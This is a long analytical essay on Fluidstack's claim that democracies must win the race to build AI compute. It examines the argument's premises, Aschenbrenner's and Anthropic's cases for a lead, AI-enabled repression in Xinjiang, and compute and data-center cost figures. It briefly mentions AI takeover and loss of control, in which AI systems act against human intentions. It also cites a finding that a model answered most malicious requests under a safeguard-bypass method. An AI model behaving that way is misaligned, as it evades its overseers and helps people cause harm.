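# Democratic institutions, superintelligence and the race to deploy frontier compute

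## The claim and the five steps it depends on

Fluidstack builds and operates data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), and it recruits staff with a political argument. On its home page, it calls technology "a lever for ideology" and says the mission of a generation is to put democratic values into AI, including free speech, individual liberty and "error-correcting institutions". The last phrase echoes the philosopher Karl Popper and covers elections, courts, a free press, open science and similar arrangements that expose mistakes and let people reverse them without violence. The company says that AI depends on huge clusters of computers and concludes, "Whichever ideology builds the infrastructure the fastest is the ideology that will endure."

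Fluidstack worded this claim differently in an earlier version of its *General Application*, a job advertisement for people who fit no listed role. The company promised that powerful AI would widen human choice, "but only if models are aligned with what humanity actually wants". It also said that whoever was fastest to deploy frontier compute (the chips, data centers and power used to train and run the most capable AI models) would "decide whether AI expands human freedom or shrinks it".

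The two claims differ slightly. In the earlier wording, the winner could be a firm, and it must choose whether to act for good or ill. In the current wording, the winner is a political system, and its survival follows from speed alone. The home page and the current text of Fluidstack's *General Application* no longer include the condition about alignment, which means getting models to pursue what people intend. That condition matters because a democracy that builds fastest but trains a model nobody can control has not put its values into that model.

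Fluidstack (2026) made the fullest statement of the claim in July 2026, in the announcement of a funding round. It wrote that humanity's best chance is for democracies to put their own principles into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The next sentence of the announcement repeats the older claim about who deploys fastest.

Others, including the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the AI developer Anthropic, defend the argument at greater length. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, argue for a coalition because they think no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Fluidstack states the argument most bluntly, and it is easy to see where its version skips a step.

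### What the clusters are for

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called parameters. Training determines their values. The computer predicts the next fragment of a text, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the trained parameters to produce an answer one fragment at a time.

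Training and running a model both take a lot of computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per fragment of text, and running takes two. In round figures, training a model with one trillion parameters on twenty trillion fragments of text would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,800 years. A hundred thousand such chips running at full capacity would need two weeks. Generating an answer of a thousand fragments would take one chip only two seconds, but at a billion such answers a day, running the model would take as many operations in sixty days as training it did.

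Developers also use compute for research, to test new training methods before committing to a large run. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, therefore covers research, training and inference in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer that gets chips running sooner can train sooner, try more ideas or run more copies of a finished model, but has to choose among these uses.

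The industry measures data centers in watts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. The hundred thousand chips above would draw about 150 megawatts, including the servers around them. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and roughly 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

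Fluidstack wants to deploy "100s of GW" within five years. Even 100 GW would cost $4.4 trillion at Epoch's price and require 400 data centers of 250 megawatts, the size the company hopes to finish within six months of breaking ground. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, today's largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, though those are bigger projects. The target is best read as an ambition. An earlier Fluidstack home page gave 1 GW for 2026 and 10 GW for 2027.

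Sums like these make sense only to people who expect a great deal from AI, and much of that expectation rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that yields better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Both the automated researchers and their experiments need compute. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on what such a speed-up would demand of governments, expects no time for "slow trial and error". A fast take-off would support Fluidstack's argument by raising the value of being ahead when it starts, but it also creates a problem for the argument, because elections and courts correct mistakes through slow trial and error.

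### Who pays Fluidstack

Two Oxford students, Gary Wu and Jamie Cox, started Fluidstack in 2017 to rent out gamers' idle graphics cards to researchers. The company now finds power, builds data centers and runs them. To build faster, it plans to make the buildings in modules at a factory, where robots weld and paint the parts, and then assemble the modules on site, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026).

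Fluidstack's home page names Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta as companies it builds with, and Anthropic is the most important of them. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced $50 billion of data centers with Fluidstack, beginning in Texas and New York. The Chinese business press has the fullest account of Fluidstack's finances. Huxiu's *Fluidstack 60天内估值翻2.4倍至180亿美元，Jane Street领投15亿美元融资* (2026) puts expected revenue for 2026 at $660 million, ten times the 2024 figure, and reports that it is heavily concentrated on Anthropic.

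Situational Awareness, the fund that Aschenbrenner founded, led Fluidstack's $830 million round, announced in July at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The trading firm Jane Street then led a $1.5 billion round at $18 billion. Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic, according to Huxiu, and so has Aschenbrenner's fund. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the fund's stake at an estimated $5 billion. Google guarantees some of Fluidstack's leases and has its own reason to do so. *Questa startup che aiuta Google a sfidare Nvidia ora vale 18 miliardi* (Martin, 2026) calls the startup the key to Google's strategy for challenging Nvidia in chips.

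The supplier, its main customer and its early backer all gain when data centers are built faster, and all three argue publicly that democracies need a lead in AI. Because they share this interest, their agreement is weaker evidence for the argument than agreement among three independent parties would be.

Profit is also enough to explain the hurry, without any political argument. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic has signed $530 billion of data center leases and is pressing its partners to speed up, because every server it plugs in sooner could be extremely profitable. In March 2026, after winning larger deals in the United States, Fluidstack gave up a planned one-gigawatt, €10 billion site at Bosquel in northern France and a second project south of Paris (The Energy Mag, *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects,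 Pivoting to US expansion*, 2026). France is also a democracy, so moving a gigawatt from there to the United States doesn't increase the total computing capacity in democracies, though one could reply that the capacity arrives sooner in the United States.

The company's commercial interest doesn't make the argument false, and an investor may well have bought into Fluidstack because he already believed the argument. But readers should give almost no weight to the company's own confidence, and should look hardest at the case for going slower, which a firm that sells fast deployment has little reason to dwell on. The alignment condition was the only part of the earlier wording that could have supported delay, and it is the part that disappeared.

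### Two claims in one breath

The July announcement runs together a claim about what would be good and a claim about how to get it.

The normative claim is that democratic institutions should shape superintelligence, meaning that people who answer to voters, courts and critics should decide what such systems are for and be able to change their minds. The instrumental claim is that winning the compute race is how to bring this about. This is a prediction about cause and effect, so evidence can count against it more easily than against the normative claim.

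Many people accept the first and not the second. In an interview summarized by Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he expects the present course to end by default in AI takeover and human extinction. The better future he hopes for, which he gives odds of roughly 25 to 30 percent, includes democratic processes for deciding a superintelligence's values. It would come about through international agreements, with checks built into the hardware so that each party can see that the others are complying. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* proposes "reverse alignment", the redesign of institutions and norms so that societies are ready for the AI they receive. Forethought recommends spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that power does not concentrate in one place. Building fastest in one country could work against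 that.

Conversely, someone can accept the instrumental claim without supporting democracy. An official in an authoritarian state can agree with the line about whichever ideology builds fastest and conclude that his own side should build faster. Because the claim isn't specific to democracies, publishing it widely also affects rivals.

The phrase "imbue AI with democratic values" also confuses values with institutions. A developer can train a model to defend free speech or to present both sides of a dispute, but elections and other error-correcting institutions exist outside the model, among the people who decide how to train it, who may use it and when to withdraw it. Even a model with impeccable liberal opinions would defeat the purpose if it were controlled by a few executives whom nobody could overrule.

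### Who holds a data center

River Bend, a data center campus under construction in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, shows that a data center does not belong to a country in the way that a warship does.

The landlord is Hut 8, a company with roots in bitcoin mining. It has leased 245 megawatts of capacity to Fluidstack for fifteen years, for a total of $7.0 billion (Hut 8, 2025). Fluidstack will operate the computers. Anthropic will use them to train and run its models, and J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs are financing the construction, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*. Louisiana Economic Development, the state's development agency, confirms in *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence* that Google backs Fluidstack's lease obligations. The chips inside a building may have yet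 another owner.

Where the site stands, who owns it, who operates it, who uses it and which state can shut it off are therefore separate questions. The United States can shut off River Bend because its courts and police can reach the building and its power lines. Elsewhere, a government may have some control over a foreign site through its authority over the operator or the supply of replacement chips. Cutting the power stops the machines in one building but does not affect a copy of the model's parameters in another.

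The distinctions seem to matter little at River Bend, where all the parties come from democracies (Fluidstack began in Britain), but they matter more in other cases. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, will own new data centers in the United States that Anthropic rents. A dataset from Epoch AI lists two users for Lake Mariner, a Fluidstack site in New York State: Anthropic, and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, which is not a democracy. All of Lake Mariner is therefore democratic compute if we count by location, but only part of it is if we count by user.

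Fluidstack's older sentence has the same problem. Read literally, it means that whoever deploys the hardware decides what AI does to freedom. At River Bend, that would be Hut 8 and Fluidstack, but Anthropic will choose what the models there learn. The sentence is more plausible if "whoever" means the state with legal authority over the site and the companies in it, but then someone has to show that this state would use its authority, and use it well.

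### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Democracies can stay ahead in compute by building faster.
2. More compute gives a lead in AI.
3. A lead in AI gives its holder the power to set terms for others.
4. Power held in a democracy stays answerable to institutions that correct errors.
5. Racing costs less than it wins, and no other course does better.

Step 1 contains two claims, that democracies are ahead now and that construction speed keeps them ahead. The second could be false even if the first is true. If chip supply were the bottleneck, a shorter time to power, meaning the time from approval of a project to running chips, would result in data halls with no chips to fill them.

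Step 2 holds only if the leading developers get the compute and rivals can't easily substitute something else for it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a country's total compute is only a limited guide to who has the best model. Better methods can also make up for fewer chips, and a rival may close part of the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities.

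Step 3 depends heavily on the size of the lead. A decisive lead would let its holder impose terms on every rival. A smaller one might mean only selling more software and writing more of the technical standards, and it is hard to see how that alone would settle which ideology endures. Defenders of the argument sometimes establish only the smaller lead, then draw a conclusion that requires a decisive one.

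The first three steps would read just as well if step 1 said "China" instead of "democracies". The moral case therefore depends entirely on step 4, for which Fluidstack gives no argument. Fluidstack assumes that when a democratic country gains power, its voters gain it too, though in practice the power goes to a handful of companies and an executive branch.

Judging step 5 requires comparing racing with the alternatives. The harms to weigh include war and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. The missing alignment condition belongs here. The alternatives include an international agreement, an outright ban, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

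The first four steps must all hold, which is less likely than it may seem. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴). Racing could still be justified, since 41 percent may be the best chance available. But the case would then depend on step 5, which requires an estimate of what racing puts at risk in the other 59 percent of cases, where at least one step fails.

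## The strongest case for a democratic lead

Fluidstack asserts that the fastest builder wins but doesn't explain why. Aschenbrenner gave most of the reasons in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His chapter on China makes the case, though parts of it are now dated. For instance, he ranked the best Chinese models with the second tier of American labs and tentatively expected human-level AI around 2027. But Anthropic was still using much of the same reasoning two years later.

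### A lead as a weapon and as a margin

Aschenbrenner pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, and he assumes that a government with access to them would put some to work on weapons. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the effect of a technological gap on the battlefield. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

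A century of progress in under a decade means more than ten years of ordinary progress each year. At that rate, a two- or three-year lead in superintelligence would be about as great an advantage as the coalition's lead over Iraq. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. A country that could disarm its rivals this way, with little harm to itself, would have a decisive advantage.

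He also says that a lead of mere months might be enough, but the Gulf War comparison doesn't support this. If AI produces ten years of progress per year, a two-month lead is worth less than two years of ordinary progress, and armies have often lived with gaps of that size. The claim depends on recursive self-improvement. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few months, a country slightly behind would face a far more capable AI, which could perhaps shut down its forces by hacking before anybody had built a new weapon. The main dispute about step 3 is how fast the take-off would be and whether it would translate into power.

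The second half of the chapter, on safety, may persuade readers put off by the first. Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that people will be able to control superintelligence. He thinks developers may have to stop for six months in the middle of the take-off to make sure they can control it, or shift much of their compute to that work. A developer with a two-year lead in model capability could stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so he expects it wouldn't stop.

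Aschenbrenner calls the idea of agreeing with China to slow down together fanciful as long as the race is close, and he argues from the history of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built some more would have gained very little. Under a treaty to cut to zero, a handful of hidden warheads would have given a large advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be like a treaty to cut to zero, because if a head start of a few months decides everything, each side has a strong reason to cheat and to expect the other to cheat.

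He argues that agreement becomes possible once it is clear that the United States will win the race. The United States would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime that limits the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power.

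Aschenbrenner also gives a reason for caring about step 4. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants power to stay where people can experiment, notice mistakes and change course. He concedes that superintelligence would let its holder crush dissent and that anyone would find it hard to resist doing so. His only answer to that temptation is the hope that Americans will keep to the wisdom of their constitution's framers. His argument explains why someone might prefer a democratic winner but gives little assurance about how that winner would behave.

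### From one champion to a coalition

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a group of democracies should hold the lead in AI together. He expected AI to improve health, but saw no strong reason to expect it to strengthen democracy automatically. Autocrats rely on propaganda and surveillance, and AI makes both more effective. Democracies would therefore have to work to make AI favor democracy.

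Amodei called the plan an "entente strategy", taking the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. The coalition would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to every country that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated, until they too would be better off giving up the competition and taking the offer. Amodei thought "even just a temporary" advantage might be enough, because the coalition might be able to turn it into a durable one.

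The offer of benefits distinguishes the strategy from simple supremacy, though not everyone sees the difference. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which attacks the strategy, the physicist Max Tegmark writes that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) wants America to lead but finds the plan badly under-specified. It asks, for instance, how better models would become better weapons if the Pentagon still takes years to buy anything, and how China would react to an announced plan for lasting American supremacy.

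### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic has since answered part of the first complaint by saying what size of lead it wants and which policies would produce it. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) starts from an estimate that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in capability, then describes two ways the next two years could go.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, America's lead has grown to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 and is still growing. If an American lab reaches a major new capability that year, Chinese labs don't match it until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States has leverage to bring Beijing into agreements on AI and trade. In the scenario Anthropic fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government has pushed them into factories, ministries and the army faster than America has deployed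 its own, so the Chinese models do more work despite being slightly weaker. Huawei and Alibaba have built cheap data centers across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

The two futures differ mostly in China's access to American technology. Export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, already restrict China's supply. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have kept up by getting around these controls through smuggled chips, rented time in data centers outside China, and distillation using thousands of fraudulent accounts. In one American case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted. Renting is harder to stop because the controls cover chip sales but not remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would extend them to remote use, but the Senate had not passed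 it when Anthropic wrote.

Anthropic also disputes the idea that a shortage of chips will make Chinese labs more inventive. Labs need compute to run the experiments that lead to better training methods, so a lab with more chips finds more improvements that reduce the number of chips needed. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, so that a lead in compute also becomes a lead in methods.

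Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or who puts AI to best use in business and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, or who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

It ranks intelligence highest but warns that a country with better models could still lose if its rival adopted AI faster and sold it more cheaply. It then leaves resilience aside, although that is the front on which a democracy's institutions matter most. The Arena essay emphasizes institutions over intelligence and warns that a country with "excess intelligence but dysfunctional institutions" may not remain a superpower.

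Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, so its case depends less than Aschenbrenner's on a single moment of victory. But its case is also harder to complete, because a country that needs a lead to be safe would have to keep that lead indefinitely.

The practical value of being ahead by months is easiest to see in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use those flaws against American infrastructure. In this field,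 even a lead that isn't decisive is useful if it lasts long enough for people to repair their software.

Anthropic argues, much as Aschenbrenner does, that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. It also cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about who leads, but they don't show that a narrow gap makes labs less careful, because they compare labs in two countries rather than the same labs under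 more and less pressure.

### Repression with fewer enforcers

The case also depends on an authoritarian lead being much worse than a democratic one. Its defenders argue that it would be, because AI could replace the people who carry out a dictator's orders. Dictators need people to read letters, make arrests and fire on crowds, and those people cost money, miss things and sometimes refuse. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this has always limited how repressive an autocracy can be, and that AI would remove the limit. A powerful system could read all of a country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never explicitly said so, and armed drones could then follow each of them.

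Aschenbrenner argues that robot soldiers and police could keep a dictatorship in power longer. They would obey one leader perfectly, so they would not join a coup or side with protesters, two of the ways dictatorships have ended. If he is right, a mistake by such a government could last indefinitely, because nobody inside the country could reverse it, even by violence.

The closest thing to a working example is in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China that is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes a phone app that connects police there to a central surveillance system. Researchers obtained the app, and a Berlin security firm took it apart. The central system collects data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that identify nearby phones. The app sends officers to investigate people who use more electricity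 than normal or carry a phone registered to somebody else. It marks 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and lists 36 types of people as problematic.

According to a leaked police bulletin from June 2017, reported in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in six days. Officials detained about two in three of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training" centers, which were internment camps, and placing 706 in criminal detention. *About the China Cables investigation*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, gives the same figure for the number sent to the camps.

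Anthropic cites Xinjiang as repression on a scale that humans alone could not achieve, but it still took a great many humans. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households, and that one official described colleagues with eyes red from exhaustion. Much of the software seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating a driver who isn't the car's registered owner, although the researchers could examine only the officials' app, not the central system behind it. In 2017, then, computers helped pick the people whom officials detained. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. This is closer to what Amodei fears, because superiors were already using software to make the enforcers more obedient, well before it could replace them.

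Xinjiang is too extreme a case to show whether the technology itself reduces dissent or merely accompanies a harsh campaign. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this across China in *AI-tocracy*, matching 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases from firms that make facial-recognition software. They found that local police buy more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

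It is harder to establish whether the software then works, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The economists got around this by using the weather, which police don't choose. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help to predict whether it also breaks out in a given place. The economists found that weather favorable to unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and by half where police had bought surveillance cameras along with it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of richer or better-run local governments. Police departments that bought the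 software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI. But the study is good evidence for the first part of Amodei's argument, that AI lets a government control people with fewer enforcers. It is also evidence against the belief that dictatorships can't innovate. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting.

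It is less clear how far this supports a race for frontier compute. Chinese police bought these systems in the 2010s, and an American lead in the most capable models will not take them away. A lead could affect only the systems on sale to other governments and the next generation of tools, which might not need enforcers at all. Amodei himself accepts that a balance of power between countries would not free anyone inside them. Each government could still use its own AI on its own people.

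### Where the defenders disagree

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected electricity and construction to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. China could already make chips that he considered good enough, and in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States has. He thought China might outbuild America. If so, speed of construction matters a great deal, which gives Fluidstack's slogan some support. But he was at least as worried about theft. He thought that better American methods might soon provide as much advantage as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that Chinese spies could steal them, or the finished models, from poorly guarded labs, which faster building would not prevent.

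Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of the bottleneck. It grants that China has abundant cheap energy but says chips are the constraint, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It asks the government to tighten export controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. It does not ask for faster data center construction, even though it is pressing its own suppliers to build data centers faster.

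The difference matters most to anyone who wants a lead in order to gain time for safety work. Suppose American models are ahead by the progress Chinese labs now make in twelve months. If both countries double their pace, Chinese labs will reach today's American level in six months. If China's pace halves, they will need twenty-four. A general speed-up therefore shortens the time Aschenbrenner wants to use for caution, while slowing the rival lengthens it. Fast construction helps only to the extent that China can't match it. In his 2026 essays on pacing, Amodei also considers slowing the leader.

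The defenders also want a lead for different purposes. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, put Aschenbrenner and Amodei under a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence could neutralize every rival. They note that the doctrine assumes its operators can keep the system under control. They also describe two ways to use the advantage. The leading country could stop other countries' AI programs by force or threat, or it could press those countries to join a nonproliferation regime. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope for the second. Aschenbrenner also wants to spend part of the lead on safety, but each month spent that way leaves one month less of advantage in negotiations. If the lead were 12 months, the lower end of Anthropic's target, a six-month pause would use up half of it, and a rival who saw this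 happening might wait rather than sign.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also disagree about timing. Aschenbrenner would make his offer only once China knew it had lost. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety now, though it thinks the talks will go better from a position of strength.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ most on the terms they would offer China. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, which would leave the Communist Party free to use whatever AI it has on its own citizens. Amodei wants a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he raises the possibility that autocracy is an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. His terms would protect far more people, but Beijing would be much less likely to accept them. China's leaders might give up the race in order to stay in power, so they would be very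 unlikely to agree to terms that threaten their rule.

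## Measuring who holds the compute and who builds fastest

Every version of the bargain with China requires democracies to have a lead first. They have a large lead in compute, although nearly all of it is American. Step 1 also claims that faster construction will preserve the lead, but the support for this is much weaker. China is short of chips rather than buildings, and the fastest country in the best available comparison of construction times is not a democracy.

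### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Compute counts need a common unit because chips differ in performance. Epoch AI uses the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. It divides the number of simple (8-bit) operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform. A recent Google chip performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of these chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, both of which affect how much useful work a chip does.

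The latest count by location, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), relies on customs records. It reports that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that calls for a coalition of democracies, gives about 75 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China in 2025. Its figures come from a count of large clusters, so the difference doesn't mean that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in such counts are lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

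At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

Google ranks second if we count the compute each developer uses rather than owns, though the estimates are too uncertain to say whether OpenAI was ahead of it. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together the five used 6.1 million, about 30 percent of a world stock of roughly 20 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind used only about a third of what Google owned.

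| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | over 70%, from five companies alone | just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Use, December 2025 | about 30%, from five developers alone | no estimate |

China's place in these counts is the least certain. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, and adding a mid-range estimate of these would raise China's share from 5 percent to about 8 percent. None of the three measures captures a Chinese company's use of chips it rents in Malaysia. The location count assigns those chips to Malaysia, the ownership count to the company that owns them, and the user count covers only American developers.

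This lead belongs mostly to the United States rather than to democracies as a group. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less compute than one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known site in operation. If the United States stopped being a reliable democracy, the other democracies would have very little compute of their own.

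Today's shares of compute could also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the most recent year's sales make up about 60 percent of all the computing power sold so far (1 − 1/2.5), so who gets the chips sold over the next two years matters more than who holds the present stock.

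### What a year's delay costs

A company that orders chips needs a powered building to put them in. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive for data centers. They compared the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data center, filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, across ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

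For each country, they estimated the cost of construction, chips, cooling and on-site power, along with running costs, taxes and the time needed to get power. They assumed that the owner would initially charge $10 an hour for each chip, keep the chips busy 70 percent of the time and replace them every four years. They added up twelve years of cash flow and the business's estimated value afterward, discounting future money at about 6 percent a year. The result for the American site was roughly $10 billion. They then changed one input at a time.

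| Change to the American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |
| No upfront tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |

Electricity matters less than many governments think because, in the model, it costs an AI data center under 5 percent of its revenue. Delay matters more because it postpones all the revenue. Discounting alone nearly reproduces the result. At a discount rate of 6 percent, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $9.43 billion today, a loss of $570 million.

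This makes the $550 million figure easy to trust, but it is only the price of waiting a year for any $10 billion asset, and would be much the same for a profitable toll road. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think that earlier chips let a developer train better models and attract more customers, whose spending then pays for the next generation. The figure doesn't include a separate estimate of that advantage, so it doesn't measure how much a year is worth in a contest between countries.

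Fluidstack's standard site would be 250 megawatts. If costs and revenues grow in proportion to power, a year's delay there would cost about $1.4 billion. That assumption is rough, because equipment may be cheaper for a bigger site but enough power may be harder to find. Still, saving a customer a year is worth more than a billion dollars, whether or not it is good for democracy.

Time to power is better described as the biggest factor that a government can change than as the biggest factor overall. Customer demand has a larger effect than any item in the table, since 5 percent more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent, while a year's delay lowers it by 5.5 percent. The claim that time to power matters most also rests on comparing changes of different sizes, because a one-year delay lengthens the normal American wait by half, while the other costs change by other proportions.

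### The fastest country in the model

By the model's estimates, a large project takes about 22 months from approval to its first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE also ranks first for value, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States.

These figures are awkward for anyone who uses building speed to argue for democracy. Fluidstack says on its home page that the ideology that builds fastest will endure. On these figures that would be monarchy, since the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies. Democracy also accounts for some of the American delay. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments, and often with voters who don't want the building.

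The two-month gap is too small to be strong evidence. For the American estimate, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 projects from a public dataset. Those with their own power plants averaged 13 months, and those waiting for the grid averaged 25. The researchers suspected that the dataset overrepresented unusually fast projects and expected queues to lengthen, so they raised the two figures to 18 and 30 months, which average 24. The unadjusted figures would average 19 and put the United States ahead. The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for the other countries, including the UAE.

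Democracies vary widely in the comparison, with the United States near the top and Germany at the bottom. Much of the difference comes from the electricity grid. In several countries a developer can wait years for a connection, partly because large transformers now take more than two years to arrive in North America and can take five. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more, but they cost more to run, and one of the largest manufacturers is sold out through 2028.

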